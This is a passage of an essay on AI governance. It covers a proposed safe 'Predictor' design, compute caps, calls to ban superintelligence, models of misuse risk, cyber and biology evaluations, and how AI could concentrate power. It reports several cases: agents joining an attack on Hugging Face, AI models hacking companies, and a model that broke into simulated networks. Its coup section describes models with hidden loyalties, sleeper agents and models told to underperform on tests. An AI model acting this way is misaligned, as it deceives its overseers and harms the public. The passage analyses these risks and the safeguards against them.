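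Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor could cause serious harm and still pass the safety check only if it underestimated the danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns are rare among all possible Predictors, and nothing in the training favours them. Suppose harm required 20 independent errors, each with a probability of one in ten. The chance of all 20 occurring together would be one in 10²⁰. Errors with a common cause could coincide far more often, so the proof depends heavily on its assumption that training does not concentrate on dangerous patterns by accident.

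The proof doesn't cover other dangers, such as the Predictor making mistakes because it lacks data, or people misusing its correct answers. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data-sorting program must achieve, but they haven't completed a method for achieving it.

The 2025 paper proposes that scientists use such a system to form hypotheses and design experiments, that developers use it to check the actions of riskier agents, and that researchers use it to study how to build superintelligence safely. Developers would give up training an AI on the results of its own actions, a standard way of teaching agents new tasks. People, or agents supervised by the Predictor, would have to do the work it recommended. A cautious safety limit would also block some useful answers.

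### Turning tools into agents

In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Gwern Branwen argues that people will not be satisfied with AI that only gives advice. An agent is cheaper and faster because nobody has to approve each step. It can also become more intelligent, since it can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem. A company that insists on AI that only advises may therefore lose to one that uses agents.

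A study of one company by He and colleagues gives some support to the first point. As programmers produced more code with AI, people reviewed a smaller share of the changes. This didn't require anyone to decide that human review was unimportant.

A good adviser is also easy to turn into an agent. A programmer could ask the Predictor which action would most probably achieve some goal, have a program carry out the answer, report the result to the Predictor and ask again. This loop would be an agent, even though the Predictor itself had no goals. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent such uses. Aguirre similarly admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests training models that have little ability to plan, or that avoid answering questions about what to do.

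Bengio replies that the source of the goals matters. If an ordinary agent learns a hidden goal in training, its developers may not know what that goal is. In an agent built around the Predictor, the goal would be in a separate program that people could read, and the Predictor would still give honest estimates of each action's dangers. This addresses accidents better than deliberate misuse, because people with bad intentions could remove the safety check. Aguirre assumes that if a model is widely available, someone will remove any safeguard that can be removed.

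Branwen's argument also depends on companies' incentives, which laws can change. A drug company could save money by skipping clinical trials, but it can't legally sell the drug without them. Strict liability might similarly make a slower tool more profitable than an agent that could ruin its owner. This reply to Branwen is weakest in war or in competition between countries, where nobody can hold either side liable for the harm it causes.

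### Defining and enforcing the limits

A law against excessive generality would need a way to measure it, but researchers still disagree about what general capability is. Aguirre's caps avoid this problem by counting calculations instead. He admits that computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. A cap could therefore allow a small model trained on dangerous biology while blocking a large one that forecasts the weather.

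Better algorithms would also weaken the caps. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable models, after five years developers could match a 10²⁷-calculation system with about 10²⁵ calculations. Governments would have to lower the cap a hundredfold to keep capability at the same level, and the rules would cover more and more companies.

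Another problem is that several narrow models, coordinated by an ordinary program, may together be general, capable and autonomous even if each part passes every test. Aguirre wants people to build such combinations under human control, so a law would have to judge the whole system and how people use it. Developers could change the system or its use after an inspection.

Supporters of limits can reply that the law often uses vague categories. Courts already apply special rules to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as using explosives, without an exact formula for danger. Aguirre would make the developer prove that a powerful system is safe, so regulators would not have to prove that it is AGI. He sees the caps as a way to gain time and expects them to become harder to maintain.

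### A prohibition or a balance of power

The Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until a broad consensus of scientists holds that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 71,000 people have signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who also signed, describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

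Experts might be able to establish that the first condition is met, but the second gives the public a veto even if the experts are satisfied. The statement doesn't define how broad the consensus must be or who would measure public support. It also allows bounded systems, and even AGI short of superintelligence, so it is less restrictive than Aguirre's own proposal.

In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) reports a poll by the institute in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current, largely unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president at the time, took this to mean that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes too far, because the 95% would include anyone who wanted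 fast development with a few rules.

Some people building superintelligence share part of this concern. In November 2026 Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote that superintelligence was arriving. According to TheWrap, he found it hard to imagine people controlling "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" or a system 1,000 times smarter than humans in every field. He rejected a "handover" of society to AI and called it lazy to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that people can only try to make it safe. Wang still wants to build powerful AI, but he thinks the whole industry must change course.

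Zuckerberg's answer is many superintelligent systems. At the end of his essay, he argues that the greatest danger would come from laboratories that train powerful models and keep them for themselves, since nothing could then check the strongest system. He would give billions of people agents that pursue their owners' goals, and he hopes that several laboratories will build models with different values. The agents would compete and restrain one another, as people and companies do in an economy.

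He also expects wide use to solve the problem of giving AI the right goals. He argues that people won't trust an agent with private matters if it works against them, so if billions of people use such agents and examine what they do, developers must have solved the problem. But people often adopt products with defects that appear only later. An agent could handle millions of holidays and tax returns well and still behave badly in a rare, higher-stakes situation that everyday use would not test.

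The Hugging Face incident also raises doubts about whether agents will restrain one another. Some agents objected, but about 700 joined the attack. They all came from one company and were trying to pass the same test, so they were not the independent agents Zuckerberg has in mind. Agents with different owners and values might have been less willing to cooperate. Nobody has yet tested this with systems far more capable than people.

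Zuckerberg acknowledges that self-improving AI would pursue its own goals and that nobody can count on it to be benevolent. He thinks this need not be harmful as long as people direct most of the world's intelligence, so he wants most computing power to serve them. But if Meta reserved 90% of its chips for people, and a self-improving system on the other 10% achieved the hundredfold efficiency gain he gives as an example, that system would do over 90% of the effective computing. People would keep their advantage only if their agents received the same improvements at nearly the same time.

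Aguirre replied that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times. In *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, Chan and Ortutay (2026) quote him asking why Meta thinks anyone could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He called for governments to bring about a pause and for developers to build controllable tools instead. Zuckerberg could answer that people need not control every system if the systems keep one another in check. That would not reassure Aguirre, because people could lose control to many competing machines as easily as to one.

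## Misuse when powerful systems are widely available

Even if every AI system stayed under human control, some people would use one to do harm. Wide access increases this danger by giving more people the means, and greater capability increases it because the same person can do more damage with a stronger system. Zuckerberg wants billions of people to have superintelligence, so he has to explain why none of them would use it to cause a catastrophe, or why others would be able to stop those who tried.

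### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck, since nobody has been especially careful about what to invent.

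He illustrates this by imagining that an atomic bomb could be made with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. A real bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. In the imagined case, Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept the secret for long. Other physicists would have had the same idea, and to persuade them to keep quiet he would have had to tell them why. Governments could not have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

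The hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless people sufficiently change what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together, especially when their security is at stake.
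- People have very different motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop of more than 50% in world output lasting over a decade.

A technology could also be a black ball because it gives an advantage to the country that strikes first, because it gives millions of people a reason to do slight damage that adds up, or because it has a hidden flaw. Wide access to AI matters most for the "easy nukes" kind of danger, in which too many people can cause mass destruction. How easy an attack can be before it threatens civilization depends on how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a pathogen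 that killed billions, a single success would devastate civilization.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The general protection he describes would require constant surveillance of everyone and much stronger global government. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that other people would not need their own synthesis machines. An AI developer does something similar when it keeps a model on its own servers and watches for dangerous requests.

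The economist Robin Hanson writes in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, that many people believe small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, poisons, germs or computers, but that he has yet to see data showing such a trend. He also worries that people reason badly about policy when they concentrate on very unlikely, extreme cases. The lack of a trend is some evidence about existing weapons, but much weaker evidence about a technology that nobody has invented yet, because one discovery could break any trend.

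### One harmful user among many

A simple formula shows why the number of users matters. If each of *N* users independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the probability that at least one of them does so is

*1 − (1 − p)^N*

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that a particular user causes no catastrophe. Raising it to the power *N* gives the chance that none of the *N* users causes one. The numbers in the table are invented.

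| | Users | Chance per user | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public access** | 100 million | 1 in a billion | about 9.5% |
| **Vetted users only** | 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 0.1% |

Each vetted user in the example is 1,000 times as likely to cause a catastrophe as a member of the public, perhaps because vetted users have a version with fewer safeguards. Restricting access to vetted users still makes the total risk about 95 times lower because there are so few of them. If the probabilities are annual and stay the same, the risk over ten years is about 63% with public access and 1% with vetted access.

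Nobody knows the value of *p*, and the result is very sensitive to it. With 100 million users, a chance of one in 10 billion per user gives a total risk of about 1%, while one in 100 million gives 63%. The formula shows that a tiny risk from each user can add up to a large one, but without knowing *p*, it can't establish that wide access is too dangerous.

The probability *p* is the chance that a user wants to cause a catastrophe multiplied by the chance that such a person succeeds. If one user in a million wants to cause one, there are 100 such people among 100 million users. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.5%, as in the table. A better model that raised each person's chance of success to one in 100 would raise the overall chance to 63%, even if the developer gained no users.

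The formula's most important omission is that defenders gain from AI too. If wide access helped them stop 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the 9.5% would fall to about 1%. Defenders would have to stop 99% for public access to be as safe as access limited to the vetted group. Whether they could depends on the kind of attack, so cybersecurity and biology need separate treatment.

Users may also not act independently. If somebody publishes a way around a model's safeguards, thousands of people can become more dangerous at once, and one successful attack may inspire others. Access may also spread beyond a small vetted group, as it did when someone leaked Meta's LLaMA. A fair comparison would count only the harm that AI adds, excluding attacks that would have succeeded with a textbook, and would weigh that harm against any good that other users do.

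### How attack and defence change with investment

The *offence-defence balance* is the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that this balance often changes even when both sides double their efforts. A wall along half a border is of little use, because an invader can go around it, so completing the wall more than doubles its value. In 1940 Germany invaded France by avoiding the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications that the French had not extended along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

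Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software. A program has *N* flaws, of which an attacker finds *A* and a defender finds and repairs *D*, each at random. The expected number of flaws that only the attacker knows is

*A × (N − D) / N*

as long as neither side has found all of them. For a program with ten flaws and two sides that make equal efforts, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
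|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so extra effort on both sides helps the attacker. Once each finds more than five, the defender has repaired so many that the attacker has fewer and fewer left to use. AI makes flaws easier for everybody to find, which has the same effect as more effort on both sides. Wide access to AI could therefore make software less secure at first and more secure later.

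This pattern holds only if the defender can eventually cover every point of attack. A warship probably can't, because the missiles needed to intercept everything would get in one another's way, so adding missiles on both sides would keep helping the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work.

The software model also omits two effects of AI that could offset each other. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. But programmers now produce far more code with AI, and new code brings new flaws. Defenders will gain the advantage only if they can repair flaws faster than programmers create them.

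The word "balance" can mislead because it has several meanings. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that it can refer to how hard an attack is, how much damage it does, or how strongly each side is tempted to attack. A new tool could make attacks harder but more damaging when they succeed. The paper concludes that asking which side is ahead overall is probably not very useful, because the task in either case is to help defenders. A developer still has to decide who should get a new tool first, which affects how many flaws defenders can repair before attackers find them.

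### Cybersecurity: flaws that people can repair

Zuckerberg thinks cybersecurity is a clear case for wide access. In an essay that Meta published in August 2026, he says that one person with superintelligent hacking skills could probably break into almost any system. But if everyone had the same skills, he argues, people would find and repair flaws everywhere, and systems would become more secure than they are today. He gives three reasons. Open-source software has proved more secure because more people can inspect it. Hugging Face used open models to repair its systems after a security incident. Defenders such as the police and the military will have more computing power than criminals, so they can get more from the same model.

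He expects the argument to become certain once AI can make most of the world's code verifiably secure. This corresponds to the bottom row of the table, where defenders have found every flaw. It is uncertain how long that will take and how much damage attackers will do in the meantime.

There is a good precedent for his view. For years, programmers have had automatic tools that find flaws at a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan note that these tools came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they are testing. They acknowledge that earlier changes caused harm. When computer viruses and worms were new, 15-year-olds could shut down leading shopping sites and search engines.

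A repair protects only the organisations that install it. If a software company repairs all ten flaws in a program but a hospital still runs last year's version, an attacker can use all ten against the hospital. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that optimistic results about rising investment assume that companies do invest in defence. Customers of Apple or Google benefit from some of those companies' spending, but many organisations also run software of their own, which nobody else will repair. Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies.

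The attackers' side of the balance is easier to measure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested AI systems' hacking skills since 2023. Two years before its spring 2026 tests, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks, according to AISI's account in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes Anthropic's model, announced in April 2026, as a step up in a field already improving rapidly.

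Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden data. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, taking over the whole network in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A month later, a newer version did so in six of ten attempts. The newer version was also the first model to complete a different simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

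AISI has repeatedly underestimated the speed of progress. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" that trend, though it is unclear whether they began a faster one. Doubling every 4.7 months rather than every eight means capabilities grow almost sixfold in a year instead of nearly threefold, so an organisation that updates its defences once a year falls much further behind.

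The simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring, and the testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Quinn emphasises in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that AISI therefore could not determine whether Mythos Preview could harm a well-defended system. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that was actively defending itself, which partly answers this question. But AISI tested only attack. To test Zuckerberg's claim, researchers would also have to give the model to the network's defenders and see whether the attacks still succeeded.

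Developers have given defenders a head start. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations and said it was too powerful for general release. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5.6 Sol. In August it tightened security around its next model, Astra, because Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety rules, according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* (2026).

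Zuckerberg also wants defenders to have a head start, although he opposes long delays. He proposes that leading laboratories give the government unfinished versions of their models during training and send engineers to help it repair critical systems. Defenders could then start work before the public release without delaying it. In proposing this, he concedes that giving everyone the same tool on the same day may not be safe enough. His disagreement with more cautious developers is therefore mainly about how long the head start should be and who should receive it, since a power company may need it as much as a government department does.

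### Biology: slow and physical defences

A software company can write a repair and send it to millions of computers in a day. A new vaccine requires research, trials, factories and people to give the injections, so even a very fast one takes months to reach most people. If infections with a new disease doubled every week, one case would become more than a million in 20 weeks. Doctors also can't restore a patient's body from a backup, as technicians often can with a computer's data.

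Better AI may not close this gap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz et al.) suggests that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. The danger is greatest if models approach a limit on how well they can do the relevant task, because defenders would then lose the advantage of a better model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology, and warns that AI may increase it.

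Zuckerberg treats biological and chemical weapons separately and is less confident about them. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so on a significant scale, perhaps because, unlike cybercrime, it isn't profitable. He wants AI laboratories to keep reducing the risk in their models and governments to control dangerous materials, which he thinks will be easier than controlling knowledge. He also wants regulators to test and approve new treatments faster. He says the strategy should change if harmful examples begin to appear.

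Casey Newton, the journalist who writes Platformer, replies that Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic or a catastrophic cyberattack. People usually make technology safe by correcting mistakes, which works only if they can recover from the first one. Newton agrees that concentrated AI power would be terrifying but doesn't accept that giving it to everyone is the remedy. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of Meta.

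The objection is strongest against Zuckerberg's plan to adjust once harmful examples emerge. If the first example killed millions of people, the adjustment would come too late for them. The objection applies less to his proposals on materials and treatments, since governments could adopt those before any harm occurred. Zuckerberg could also answer that restricting biological AI would itself cause deaths by delaying cures. How to weigh those deaths against a possible pandemic depends partly on how likely the pandemic is, and there is little evidence on that.

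### A trial with laboratory novices

The best direct evidence of how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use only the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, with no instructions beyond the goal of each task.

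Their five tasks together modelled how someone might make a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus they produced was harmless. They had to measure small amounts of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce the virus and measure genetic material. The main question was how many people would complete the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

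| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close. People with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. They got further through the tasks overall, and a higher share of them completed the step at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

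The models did poorly at some of the hardest work. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less confident in it, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

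The trial can't rule out a substantial effect. Its designers had assumed about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group would complete the central tasks, but hardly anyone did. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

If AI made each would-be attacker 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the 9.5% risk in the earlier example would rise to 13%. If it made them 2.62 times as likely, the risk would rise to 23%. These figures only illustrate the scale, because the trial did not test an attack. Its tasks were easier than a real attempt because the laboratory was already equipped, the tasks were separate, and the researchers had simplified some of them. But a determined group could work for longer than eight weeks, recruit a biologist or learn to use the models better.

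The models are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that a frontier model could do, and mention newer biological tools that make fewer sequence errors. A model that corrected the participants' DNA designs might have removed one of the main obstacles. The trial shows that models with high scores on biology tests did not give beginners reliable laboratory skills in 2025, but it is not good evidence that giving everyone a much stronger system would be safe.

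### Resilience or nonproliferation

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in their 2026 essay that society should rely mainly on resilience rather than on nonproliferation. Nonproliferation depends on one barrier, and everyone is exposed once it fails. Resilience spreads defences across many places and also works against attackers who don't use AI.

Some writers use the comparison with nuclear weapons to show what they think AI nonproliferation would require. To limit the spread of nuclear weapons, governments needed a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Their task was made easier because a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and easy to recognise. AI has no such bottleneck, since the main techniques are public and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce,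 a government would have to restrict open weights, then ordinary access through developers' servers, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers.

They call such measures "extraordinary" to the extent that the measures restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypass the normal democratic process. They don't reject every measure of this kind, but they want stronger reasons for the more extraordinary ones. As a warning, they cite the American government's attempt to limit encryption software, which it feared would help criminals. Officials imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released such software. Courts and later governments removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

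Instead of restrictions, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend rewards for people who report software flaws, and AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids. For biology, they want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking of dangerous materials, and trusted experts to look for gaps in the defences by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI. An attacker who has learned everything they can from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can intervene at those points. The biology trial gives this some support, since most participants failed even with a laboratory and AI.

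The journalist Derek Thompson takes the opposing view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He praises Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay and agrees that the economic evidence so far fits it, but he asks what would follow if it were wrong. Cars changed the world, he writes, but "they did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses", whereas AI that improves itself might rapidly acquire dangerous abilities. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he argues that extraordinary rules, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous, are justified because even developers don't know in advance what a new model will be able to do. They object that he doesn't specify which restrictions he supports or where they should stop.

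The unexpected abilities Thompson describes are a problem for targeted defences. A screening system for DNA orders catches the sequences its designers thought to include, but doesn't help against an attack that doesn't involve ordering DNA. More general preparations, such as spare hospital capacity and backup power, would help in a disaster nobody foresaw. But they reduce the damage rather than prevent the attack, so they are a poor defence against a pathogen that could kill billions.

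In the misuse formula, nonproliferation reduces the number of people with a dangerous capability, while resilience reduces each person's chance of success or the damage that follows. A society can do both, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions may help briefly by giving defenders time to prepare. A few months is enough time to repair much important software but not to build vaccine factories or retrain a country's hospital staff, so a short delay helps much less against biological weapons unless governments have already begun that slower work.

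Kapoor and Narayanan admit that work on resilience has been neglected. It requires the American government to pass laws, provide money and coordinate many agencies, none of which it does well. Restrictions on AI companies are politically easier because a president can impose some of them alone, and the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. When Kapoor and Narayanan wrote, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency rules and independent audits, which both camps support. A developer that releases a powerful model on the assumption that society will adapt is therefore relying on defences that governments have mostly not built.

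## Who gains power under each goal

Keeping a dangerous model among a few trusted users makes misuse less likely but gives those users an advantage over everyone else. A developer that pursues the capability goal creates this problem whenever it decides its best system is too dangerous to release. Under the broad-use goal, a company that supplies AI to billions of people may gain power over all of them.

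### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A coup normally takes many people, because enough soldiers have to obey the orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. They mean systems that can control robots and that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, persuasion and strategy. They estimate that if such systems matched the efficiency of the human brain by 2030, one company could run 1 to 10 billion copies. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so the copies would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people.

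Access to these systems could narrow in two ways. The number of leading projects may fall because costs rise, one project automates its research and pulls ahead, or a government merges several projects for security. Within a project, executives could demand unrestricted access for themselves and deny it to their staff. Today hundreds of researchers need the best model to do their jobs, but if AI systems replaced them, only the executives might still have access. They could also hide how capable the model was by telling it to do badly on tests.

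The people with access could look for weak points in a constitution, plan a propaganda campaign or break into an army's computers. They could also design and manufacture weapons in secret, which is nearly impossible today because so many people have to take part. They would not need to control a whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

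Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the evidence consists of plausible steps and hypothetical scenarios. Some of the early steps resemble what companies already do. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and it used an unreleased model to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Its chief executive, Amodei, admits in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI companies are among those who might abuse powerful AI. They own large data centres, know best how to use the models, and in some cases have many millions of daily users.

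The value of exclusive access depends on how long it lasts. In 2025, the best models were about three months ahead of open-weight ones, which is not long to plan and carry out a coup. But if AI made one project's research ten times faster, a three-month lead would amount to two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

Forethought recommends sharing each capability with several independent parties, and choosing those parties based on how dangerous the capability is. The worst arrangement is for only one person to have a capability. Almost everyone could have AI help with strategy. Hacking skills would go first to people who protect critical systems, and AI research skills to a developer's employees and outside auditors. Weapons design would not be shared widely, and several government bodies would oversee it.

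In the earlier misuse example, 1,000 vetted users were much safer than 100 million members of the public, but that advantage also depends on who controls the 1,000. Users from rival parties, companies and public bodies can watch one another. If they all answer to the same chief executive, vetting them protects the public from terrorists but doesn't stop the chief executive from misusing the AI through them.

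### Leaders who no longer need other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them may refuse. AI systems and robots that could do all this work would remove that check, and their makers could train them to obey a single person.

Forethought describes how this might happen without anyone planning a coup. During a crisis, an army buys robots to replace soldiers. The manufacturers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first, because everyone is in a hurry and the head of state is the lawful commander. Years later the head of state gives an illegal order, and the robots obey it. In civilian ministries, governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers, and this may be what limits a leader. Cheap AI officials would let a leader enforce every minor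 rule against political opponents.

A system could also be secretly loyal to someone. Suppose a chief executive orders an obedient AI workforce to give the next model a hidden loyalty. That model helps to build its successor and passes the loyalty on, and eventually an army buys a later model that behaves perfectly in every test. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but these were simple demonstrations. In 2025 it would have been very hard to train a leading model this way without colleagues noticing.

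Several safeguards could interrupt these plans:

- Armies could buy systems from several suppliers that use different underlying models, so that no single hidden loyalty would be enough.
- Large groups of autonomous weapons could require orders from several people, and have an off switch that does not depend on the AI's judgment.
- Developers could divide the training of a model among separate teams and have more than one person review all the code.
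- Auditors could examine the training data and code as well as the finished model. They could also keep a digital fingerprint of its weights, which would reveal any later tampering.

A determined leader might remove some of these safeguards. Forethought replies that many people seize power only when a good opportunity arises, so it helps to make such opportunities rare. A government also can't change the terms of a supplier's contract on its own.

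Ordinary incentives could leave people with less power even if nobody broke the law. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this *The Intelligence Curse* in a 2025 essay series, after the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil money have less reason to educate their citizens or listen to them. If AI did most of the valuable work, states and companies would similarly have less reason to invest in people.

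Workers would lose bargaining power if their government came to rely on AI companies for revenue. In an example with invented numbers, a government gets 90% of its revenue from taxing people's work. A general strike that halves this income costs the government 45% of its revenue, so it will probably negotiate. If it gets only 10% from taxing work and the rest from AI companies, the same strike costs it 5%.

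The comparison with oil also gives some hope, because Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. Strong institutions can survive a change in where a state's money comes from, though Norway still needed its people for nearly everything except the oil revenue. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes people more productive and to spread it widely, which would preserve some of the bargaining power that Brynjolfsson also wants to protect.

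*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose power without any ambitious leader taking it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. That dependence disappears as companies and officials replace people with AI, one reasonable decision at a time. People might still vote and shop, but they would have less and less influence over the results. Companies that kept humans in charge would lose customers to those that didn't, and the successful companies could then lobby for laws that suited them.

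This possibility is awkward for supporters of the broad-use goal because it would come about through widespread adoption. If a billion people each let an AI agent choose their news, investments and suppliers, they would have excellent access to AI but might have little control over the economy. The outcome depends on whether AI replaces people or only assists them. US employment and adoption figures so far show nothing close to wholesale replacement, so the argument is a forecast about much more capable systems.

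### High costs and few suppliers

Training a frontier model is very expensive, but using it to answer one more question costs little. An industry with this cost structure tends towards *natural monopoly*, in which one supplier can serve the whole market more cheaply than several can. Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek made this argument in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), and Forethought gives it as one reason to expect fewer leading projects.

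Suppose a model costs $10 billion to develop, each job it does costs $1 in electricity and chips, and customers want 10 billion jobs. A single supplier spends an average of $2 per job. If five suppliers each develop a model and do a fifth of the jobs, the average is $6. The largest company can therefore undercut its rivals until they give up, then raise its prices.

Anthropic's accounts fit the first half of this story, since the company earns a wide margin on serving customers but spends far more on computing power for research. The second half has not happened, because several companies still compete at the frontier and copy one another's advances within months.

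Cheap copying can reverse the result. If a follower in the example needed only $1 billion to develop a similar model, it could do 2 billion jobs at an average cost of $1.50, less than the leader's $2. Monopoly is more likely where customers always need the best system, or where a leader keeps its best model private so that nobody can learn from its answers. Governments can affect both the cost of entry and the rewards of dominance, for example by blocking mergers, stopping a cloud company from favouring its own models, or letting smaller developers use public computers.

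*All Watched Over*, a 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory by someone who works on AI safety, compares AI with the large, expensive IBM computers of the 1960s. Many people on the American left then hated computers as instruments of the military, but a group of hobbyists thought small, cheap machines could free people from central control, and their movement led to the personal computer. The essay points out that the best AI is moving in the opposite direction, into ever larger data centres. The few organisations that can afford such systems may then capture all the economic value they produce.

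### Users who depend on a platform

A company can gain power over users even if it gives them an excellent product. A personal agent that has managed someone's health, money and friendships for five years has information that a new agent would lack. If the company then raises the price or changes how the agent behaves, the user may still be better off staying than leaving. A million users could each sensibly decide to stay, leaving the company free to set terms that nearly all of them dislike.

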